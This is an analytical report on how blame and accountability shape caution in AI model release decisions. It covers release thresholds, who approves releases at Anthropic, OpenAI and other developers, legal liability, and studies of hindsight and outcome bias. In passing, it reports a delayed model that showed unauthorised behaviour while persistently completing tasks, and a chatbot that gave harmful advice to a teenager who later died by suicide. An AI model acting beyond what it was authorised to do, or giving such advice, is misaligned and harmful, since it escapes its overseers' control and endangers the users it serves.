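# How blame and personal accountability affect caution in AI release decisions

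## Release decisions and the two ways to get them wrong

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a model it has trained, when, and with what protections. Someone has to make that choice on incomplete evidence. People will want to know who approved a model that does serious harm, but hardly anyone will ask who held back a model that would have done much good and no harm. For decades, researchers have studied how this imbalance affects caution, mostly in medicine and other regulated fields. They have measured very little of this effect inside AI developers, so most claims about how it affects AI releases are inferred from other fields.

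### What a developer decides at release

Release decisions can be more complicated than a yes or a no, though news reports tend to treat them that way. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) adds in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic adopted two separate restrictions, on which CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company paused general release of new frontier models (the most capable of their time) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that catch harmful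 requests. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while testing went on. The six-week delay in the headline applied to the training of the next model, a distinction that Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* keeps clear.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access to a model, from closed to open. Only the developer can use a fully closed model. In a staged release, the developer releases the model in steps and studies the effects between them. With hosted access, people use the model through a website or app that the developer runs. With access through an API (a connection between a customer's software and the developer's servers), outsiders can build on the model while the developer watches for misuse and can cut a user off. Users of a downloadable model get its weights (the numbers that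 make up the trained model), which makes its safety controls easier to disable. A fully open release makes everything available, including the training data. The developer can also vet users at several of these levels, which is why *Beyond Release* (2025) describes a release decision as a choice about what becomes available and to whom.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers on the scale. It sets the extra harm expected from a model on a public API at 1. Access for vetted users falls below 1, while open weights can exceed it because anyone can copy and retrain the model or build it into automated tools. The values are illustrative, but the same model does carry a different risk at each level of access.

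Developers can also vary the timing of a release and its safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk. If that is still unacceptable, the developer adds more safeguards, halts the release or recalls the model. This loop works well with a small, hosted release, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out leaves time to find problems and makes the system easy to update or withdraw. Developers can't do the same with weights that people have already downloaded. A staged plan can also fail if the weights leak, and Solaiman recounts that those of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release in 2022.

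### False approval and false refusal

A developer makes a false approval when it releases a model it should have held back, and a false refusal when it withholds, delays or restricts a model it should have released. Whether it should have released the model depends on what the model would actually do once people had it, which the decision-makers can only estimate.

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Releasing it would be a false approval if the developer trusted filters that miss reworded requests, and criminals used the model to break into a hospital's records. If the filters were good enough but the developer doubted them and kept the model back for six months, that would be a false refusal. Hospital security teams couldn't use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems during the delay. Some of those hospitals may suffer break-ins too,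 though nobody will trace them to the delay.

Real cases are harder to classify. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Solaiman notes that the method set off a debate and that others still recommend it. More recently, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Either delay may have been a false refusal, but we can't know because the delay kept anyone from seeing what an immediate release would have done.

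False approvals leave evidence. To show how harm can build up over many separate chats, Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chat records contained harmful advice and 1,275 mentions of suicide. The case does not settle whether OpenAI was wrong to release the model, but it shows that the victim of a release can be an identifiable person, with a family and a transcript that a court or a journalist can read.

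The people harmed by a false refusal usually can't be identified. If the model had been released, some patients would have been diagnosed sooner and some small firms would have survived, but nobody can say which ones. Solaiman counts lack of access as a harm because it can reduce a group's opportunities, though she calls it one of the more abstract kinds. Amodei describes an exception in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He can identify his father as a victim of delay only because the cure eventually arrived, and even then he doesn't identify an official who refused it.

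The developer, unlike the public, notices a refusal at once. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), mentions revenue and commercial lead that Anthropic gave up for its mission. So although the public is silent about false refusals, sales staff and investors may complain loudly inside the company.

### The release threshold

The simplest way to work out how likely serious harm must be before a developer should withhold an AI model is to assume that the model is either safe or seriously harmful, and that the developer either releases or withholds it. Let p be the probability that the model causes serious harm if released. If the released model is safe, people gain a benefit B. If it causes serious harm, they suffer a harm H, net of any good the model also does. Withholding the model has a value of zero.

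Releasing then brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected harm of pH. Release is the better choice when

(1 − p)B > pH.

Adding pB to both sides gives B > p(B + H), and dividing by B + H gives

p < B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the release threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which the decider still releases. If B is 1 and H is 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. At a probability of 0.5%, release is worth 0.995 − 0.495, a gain of 0.5. At 1%, it is worth 0.99 − 0.99, or zero. At 2%, it is worth 0.98 − 1.98, a loss of 1.

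Only the ratio of H to B matters, so nobody needs to estimate either one separately. The same rule applies whenever one of two possible mistakes is worse than the other. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for donated kidneys, which an AI system either keeps in the normal order of offers or routes outside it. If wrongly diverting a kidney is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in the normal order, the system should keep it there only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI models. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of just under 1%.

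Access can be restricted to different degrees, so someone making a real release decision faces several thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that limited access provides half the benefit of full release and causes a tenth of the harm, with B and H still at 1 and 99.

| Probability of serious harm | Full release | Limited access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +0.80 | +0.48 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
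| 2% | −1.00 | +0.29 | 0 |
| 10% | −9.00 | −0.54 | 0 |

Full release is the best choice below about 0.6%, limited access between about 0.6% and 4.8%, and withholding above that. A developer that considers only full release or withholding will be either too permissive or too cautious throughout the middle range.

The value of zero for withholding is the weakest part of the model. A delay gives the developer time to learn more and keeps later options open, so it is worth more than zero. But a rival may release something similar in the meantime, and then the delay prevents less harm than H implies.

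### When caution is too much

A release officer is over-cautious when they set a stricter risk threshold than weighing the harms and benefits to everyone affected would justify. If a threshold of 1% is justified and the officer refuses every model above 0.1%, each model refused at 0.2% deprives the public of an expected 0.8 units of benefit.

The definition depends on the threshold, not the outcome. If an officer refuses to release a hundred models, each with a 2% chance of serious harm, about 98 of them would have done no harm. A critic who reviewed them one by one could call nearly every refusal a mistake, and would be right in the sense that these were false refusals. Yet releasing all hundred would have brought 98 units of benefit and 198 of harm, so the officer was right to refuse every time. People who know the outcomes find this hard to accept (psychologists call the tendencies involved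 hindsight bias and outcome bias), but with a threshold as low as 1%, most justified refusals near it will look needless afterwards. Likewise, a release that caused no harm may still have been reckless.

A clean test record also does not prove that a refusal was over-cautious. Kaur considers a tester who thinks a model is equally likely to give a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the probability of the worse case falls from 50% to only about 44%. Bringing the odds down to 1 in 100 would take 9,204 clean prompts, or 92,097 if the harms were ten times rarer. A decider with a strict but justified threshold may therefore have to refuse or restrict a model that has passed every test.

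The larger difficulty is that B and H are judgements. Someone who puts the harm at 9 times the benefit gets a threshold of 10%, and someone who puts it at 9,999 times gets 0.01%. If a developer withholds a model with a 2% chance of serious harm, the first person will call the developer over-cautious, while the second would have withheld the model at a far lower risk. They may disagree about the decision even though both calculated correctly and agree on every test result.

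Public disputes usually mix this disagreement with one about p. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Their argument is about development as a whole rather than a single release, and it is more about how fast the danger can fall than how bad it would be. Still, Amodei presents certain steps as caution that requires sacrifice, and Lifland considers those same steps too little.

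This makes over-caution hard to detect from outside. An officer who refuses at 0.5% may have a high estimate of H, or may be counting damage to their own career as well as harm to everyone else. To tell which, an outsider would need the officer's estimate of the risk and the weights behind the decision, ideally written down beforehand.

### Accountability, blame and who decides

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can attach consequences to it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a written record gives only what they call answerability, which becomes accountability when the explanation can have consequences, such as a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. Blame is condemnation after harm. Accountability and blame often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An officer can be accountable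 for a release that went well, or for a refusal. An engineer with no say in a release can be blamed for it on social media. Even after a disaster, a reviewer who finds that an officer weighed the evidence properly can hold that officer to account without condemning anyone.

Much depends on who has the authority to decide. In the simplest arrangement, one named person, the responsible officer, approves or refuses the release and answers for the choice. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour this because they want every consequential decision to have an identifiable owner, so that responsibility is not diffused across a committee. They add that one person should not have to answer for the failure of a whole institution.

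When a committee decides by vote, its voting rule shifts the balance between the two errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the standard family of rules, in which a proposal passes if at least k of n members approve. In a committee of five, unanimity requires five approvals, a simple majority three, and the most permissive rule only one. Given the same opinions, unanimity produces the fewest false approvals and the most false refusals. Written policies do not always make clear whether a committee decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that external deployment may go ahead only after the "appropriate governance function" has found the safety case adequate. That function could be a committee or one executive.

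An advisory body makes recommendations, but someone else decides. Outside evaluators now working within Anthropic, including the testing organisation METR, come close to this role. CyberScoop reports that they have "employee-like access" to the models, and Rosenbacke and colleagues object that such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a release. The officer can overrule them, but if harm follows, an approval given after a warning is much harder to explain.

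## Who decides on releases at AI developers

Senior executives at large AI developers usually make the final decision on whether to release a model. Staff prepare the evidence for them, and directors or trustees can sometimes intervene. Anthropic and OpenAI describe these roles in more detail than their competitors. Anthropic bases its decisions on reports that two executives must approve, while OpenAI's chief executive decides with advice from a committee.

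### Anthropic

Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, company experts first assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

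The Trust is an outside body that exists to hold Anthropic to its mission, and it elects some of the company's directors. When the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity in the company. They therefore have less to gain from a release than the executives do, but they normally learn of a decision only after the executives have made it.

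The board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Such a case can justify releasing a very dangerous model if competitors' models are about as dangerous, so it makes sense to ask more people to agree to it. In these cases, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

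Requiring another approval makes it less likely that a developer releases a model it should hold back, but more likely that it refuses one it should release. If a model deserves to be released and each approver independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, two approvers will both agree 81% of the time. If the board and the Trust each count as one more approver, all four will agree only about 66% of the time. In practice they all read the same report and comments, so their judgements are far from independent and the drop from 81% to 66% is probably smaller.

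Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every new model, but if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy is less clear about who approves such a release. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions", and does not mention the chief executive at that point. The officer could therefore be the only person whose approval the policy requires for a model released between reports, although a major release without the chief executive's agreement is hard to imagine. The policy also does not explain what happens if the two disagree about a Risk Report.

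Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy doesn't specify who holds the post, who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both men are co-founders of the company, so each had personal reasons to want its releases to succeed.

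The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, checks major contracts against it, and works with the chief executive to propose changes to it. The board approves those changes after consulting the Trust. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report this anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, it must reach at least one board member. These channels make it harder to hide an improper approval. They would do little to help an employee who thinks the company is holding back a useful model for no good reason, because excessive caution seldom breaks the policy.

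Anthropic asks its executives to consider benefits, since every Risk Report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. A release threshold expresses the same comparison. The policy is more lopsided about past decisions. If Anthropic put certain powerful models to use internally between reports, the next report must discuss whether those decisions still "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". The policy doesn't require a similar review of decisions to hold a model back. An executive who approved internal use may therefore have to defend the choice once its consequences are known, while one who delayed it may never have to.

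A separate review gives the executives some protection. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't assess how the company's decisions turned out, so an executive who followed every step would pass even if a model later did serious harm.

Outside reviewers may comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports but cannot stop a release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR, basing it only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's policy promises more freedom to anyone who carries out a full external review, allowing them to publish anything except confidential information.

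Anthropic must arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever the Trust asks for one. Even without a request, it must arrange a full external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out important information. The company's models may already count as highly capable. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relies on reporting by Gizmodo, states that Anthropic's stock market filing of 10 November 2026 treated the threshold as reached.

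#### What has changed in the policy

Anthropic has amended the policy three times since version 3.1 took effect in April 2026, and it lists no change to who makes the final decision. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Trust more influence. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for analysing models between reports.

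Before version 3.4, all employees with regular clearance could read the complete Risk Report. Anthropic now has to share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. The company attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to check the executives' reasoning against all the evidence. The same version redefined the threshold for automated research, allowed a report to describe models as they stood up to 30 days earlier, required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts something, and let several outside reviewers divide a report between them.

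An older change has probably had a greater effect on decision-makers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, it has committed to delays only in particular competitive situations. For example, it will delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety case if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that capable. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other situations. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November Amodei postponed training the next model, although no safety incident had prompted the decision.

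Under the old rule, an executive who delayed a model could tell frustrated colleagues and investors that the policy required it. Under the new rule, the decision to delay or release a model is more often a personal judgement that the executive has to defend. It is reasonable to expect executives to feel more exposed whichever they choose, though nobody has measured this.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that giving senior executives, the board and the Trust a chance to veto major advances is one of the commitments that matter most. He also points out that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so outsiders must ultimately trust the company's leaders.

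### OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is closer to a single responsible officer with an advisory body. The company describes it in Appendix B of the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both and can recommend release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accepts the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

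OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little power. The company's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and its chair to a two-year term. The leadership can also decide without the group, so members cannot block a release by delaying their recommendation. A written warning might still make a chief executive hesitate, because he would have to explain later why he ignored it. But members who hope for another term have a reason to avoid writing one. These are inferences from the rules, and OpenAI has not published enough about the group's advice for outsiders to check them.

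Delegating a release decision also affects who takes the blame. If the chief executive hands the decision to a deputy, the deputy accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. The public would probably still blame the chief executive for a disaster, since few people outside the company would know the deputy had decided.

OpenAI's board has more formal power over releases than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can examine decisions and demand information from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The wording doesn't limit this power to decisions to release, so the board could in principle order the company to release a model that the chief executive had withheld. The agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 strengthen only the power to stop releases, by letting the committee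 require more safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, on the argument that OpenAI's release would then add little risk. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic relies on its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust to catch a bad argument of this kind, while OpenAI relies more on public criticism.

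These rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates to 2023 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The old framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a new model under it and linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model needs before it can move to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI may take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, but it has a good deal of choice about when to do so.

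Whether the team that produced much of the evidence still exists is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traces the news to the Financial Times, which reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. According to both, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI added that the research leaders in these areas report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, whom it had not previously named in that role.

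The arrangement could make accountability clearer, since each kind of risk has an owner whom the company can question if something goes wrong. Constantin objects that no single team sees all the risks together any more. A model's risk might be tolerable in each subject but too high overall, and Jain, the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive would then have to notice this.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

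Four other developers reveal less about who decides. In the frameworks they published in 2025, only Microsoft identified the decision-makers by position, and none named an individual.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework comes closest to designating a responsible officer. Staff prepare a recommendation, in which they must argue that they have reduced the model's risks enough and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to approve it. They must also judge whether the staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. The board oversees the process, but the framework gives it no specific power to reverse a release.

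Meta's Frontier AI Framework assigns release decisions to "a leadership team". Research and product staff first review the residual risk, with help from other specialists if necessary. The team can then approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Outsiders can't tell who belongs to the team or whether it votes.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is vaguer still, leaving the decision to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". The February 2025 version mentioned three internal councils that might review the company's response to a model with dangerous capabilities, but did not specify which would have the final word.

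xAI does not identify a decider at all in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. The company does intend to give particular people responsibility for reducing particular risks, such as those from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. These "risk owners" could turn out to be important, but xAI does not explain whether any of them can stop a release.

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is named in public |
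|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts and, usually, outside commenters | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust when marginal risk is central | No specific power stated | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, officer from 2024 |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Sam Altman, chief executive; Saachi Jain, head of safety; Zico Kolter, committee chair from 2024 |
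| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | No specific power stated; the board oversees | No one in the framework |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists | "A leadership team" | Not stated | No one in the framework |
| Google DeepMind | Not clearly stated | "Appropriate governance function" | Not stated | No one in the framework |
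| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No one in the framework |

When an AI developer doesn't publicly name who approves its releases, staff may still know exactly whose approval they need. Because the public doesn't know who that is, it would probably blame the company or its chief executive for a harmful release. An unnamed executive has less to fear from the public than a named one, and may worry more about what colleagues think.

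### Whom the law holds responsible

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the law on frontier models in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three place the main duties on the developer, and none sets a penalty for the individual who approved a release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. If a chief executive skipped a step the framework required, the company would face the fine. The law sets no level of risk above which a model can't be released.

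Fining developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic addresses laws such as California's in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding about internal deployment. If Calvin is right, much of the detailed procedure that the two executives follow is voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which makes two legal entities responsible for compliance. Those entities can pay a fine, but they don't have the kind of career or reputation that makes an individual cautious.

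New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also penalises the developer, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The European Union can impose much larger fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, goes further than the American laws in specifying who is responsible inside the company. Signatories must assign a board-level committee to oversee the most serious risks and make particular executives, such as the head of research or the head of product, responsible for those risks. Other staff must monitor the work and check it independently. However, the code does not make the responsible executives personally liable for a fine.

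Individuals can still face claims under laws that are older and more general than those on frontier AI. In August 2025, the parents of the 16-year-old who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, Altman and unnamed employees. They accused Altman of speeding up the model's launch and bypassing safety checks. An accusation in a lawsuit isn't proof, but having to answer one is a burden on the person accused.

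Shareholders can also use company law to hold officers personally accountable. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, and a Delaware court ruled in 2023 that officers, like directors, have a duty to watch for serious problems in their part of the company. Shareholders who sue over that duty generally have to prove bad faith, such as deliberately ignoring warnings, so an officer who weighed the evidence honestly and got it wrong should not be liable. Officers owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so members of the public harmed by a release would have to sue on other grounds.

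Shareholders would have an even harder time suing over a false refusal, because courts rarely second-guess an honest business decision to delay a product. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others the company affects, which gives them a legal defence for holding a model back even if the delay costs the company a lot of money.

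## How people assign blame after harm

Suppose a responsible officer approves the model from the earlier example, which is good at finding flaws in software. The officer puts the chance of serious harm at 0.6%, below the justified threshold of 1%, so release is the right decision. Criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's records. Journalists, jurors and politicians, already knowing about the break-in, will judge how likely it was, how good the decision was and who deserves the blame. Psychologists have studied each of these judgements, but mostly with stories about wars, floods, surgery and vaccines, so applying their results to AI releases is an inference.

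### Hindsight bias

People who know that something happened tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. The classic evidence for this hindsight bias comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British troops and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four outcomes.

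In a study by Fischhoff, students who didn't know how a war had ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across 24 such comparisons covering several events, those who had read an outcome always rated it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He then asked new groups to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, but the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. The gap was 8.7 points when he asked people to guess how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. So a juror who honestly tries to imagine what the release officer knew will probably still overestimate how obvious the danger was.

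Fischhoff also calculated that people who learned that an outcome had happened gave it roughly double the odds. If the same happened to the officer's 0.6%, observers would put the risk at about 1.2%, and a risk that was below the threshold would appear to have been above it. The least likely outcome Fischhoff tested had an average advance estimate of about 6%, well above 0.6%. But the odds rose more for outcomes that had seemed less likely, so the effect on rare AI harms could be larger.

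Attempts to replicate the original hindsight bias study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, came from projects that also studied symptoms of depression. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in surgeons, nurses and voters, so the original result was probably not a fluke.

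Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found that a higher estimate of the risk often leads to blame. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ someone through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to cause a flood, which would do $1 million of damage. The precaution was therefore worth its cost only if the chance of a preventable flood in any year was above 10%. This rule works the same way as the release threshold.

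In the foresight group, students heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. Only 6 of 25 (24%) said it should. The hindsight group heard nearly identical evidence as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city was responsible because it hadn't hired one. In this group, 15 of 26 (58%) held the city responsible. In a third group, the judge also warned students about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 (56%) still held the city responsible.

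The study used few students, and they didn't deliberate as a jury would. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame, which a planning meeting doesn't. But if the result holds more widely, most people will call many developers negligent after an accident for skipping a precaution that most people would also have skipped.

### Outcome bias

An observer who accepts that the risk was 0.6% could still think less of the decision because it ended badly, which is called outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 20 students the probabilities that the decider had known, to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. In one story, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead.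 Students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tested this story again with 692 people online, after publishing their plan. Each person saw only one version, whereas in the original each student had rated every version and some had repeated answers they remembered.

| Who decided | 1988, success | 1988, failure | 2023, success | 2023, failure |
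|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In both studies, failure lowered the rating more when the physician had decided than when the patient had. A release officer is more like the physician, since other people bear most of the risk. Even after the patient died, the average rating in the larger study stayed above zero, meaning people still leaned towards calling the physician's decision correct. People might be harsher about an AI release that harms those who never agreed to the risk, although neither study tested this.

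Believing that outcomes shouldn't matter does little to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had shown the bias anyway. In the replication, only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, even though they knew as much about the risk as the physician did.

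The replication also contradicted the prediction that people would hold deciders more responsible for failures than for successes. Participants rated responsibility at 6.0 out of 7 after a success and 5.5 after a failure. Deciders can evidently get credit as well as blame. A release officer may get less credit than a surgeon, though, because the people who benefit from a model are harder to identify than a patient who recovers.

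An officer who withholds a model largely avoids outcome bias, because nobody finds out what would have happened if it had been released. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey tested how people judge a decision when they do find out. Participants judged choices such as taking $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a risky choice about 10 points higher when it paid off than when it didn't. They rated passing up the riskier option about 5 points higher when that option would have lost than when it would have won.

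People can therefore criticise caution for its results, though less strongly and only if they can see what was lost. For example, people could criticise an officer for withholding a model if a competitor releases a similar one and nothing goes wrong.

### Acts and omissions

People may judge a harmful release more severely than an equally harmful refusal, even when they know how much harm each mistake causes, because the release is something the officer did. This tendency to treat harm caused by an act as worse than the same harm caused by a failure to act is called omission bias.

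In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants wanted a much safer one. The reluctant ones would tolerate only about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, in effect counting a death from the vaccine as twice as bad as a death from the flu.

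Observers who felt the same way about AI would double the weight of the harm H in the release threshold. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 99, this lowers the threshold from 1% to about 0.5%. They would call the officer's release at a 0.6% risk reckless, even if they agreed with the risk estimate and showed no hindsight or outcome bias.

In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge others morally. In their best-known story, John, a tennis player, dines with his opponent the night before a match and knows that one of the salad dressings will make the man ill. In one version, John recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent is about to choose it himself and John says nothing. John wants him to fall ill in both versions, but many participants judged John more harshly for recommending the dressing than for saying nothing.

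Later studies have found the same result. *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read one version. Participants rated the recommendation as more immoral than doing nothing, and held John more responsible for the illness when he made it. Both differences were a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of similar size, which was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for people's own choices. But the true average could plausibly be anywhere from very small to large, and some signs suggested that journals had favoured positive results.

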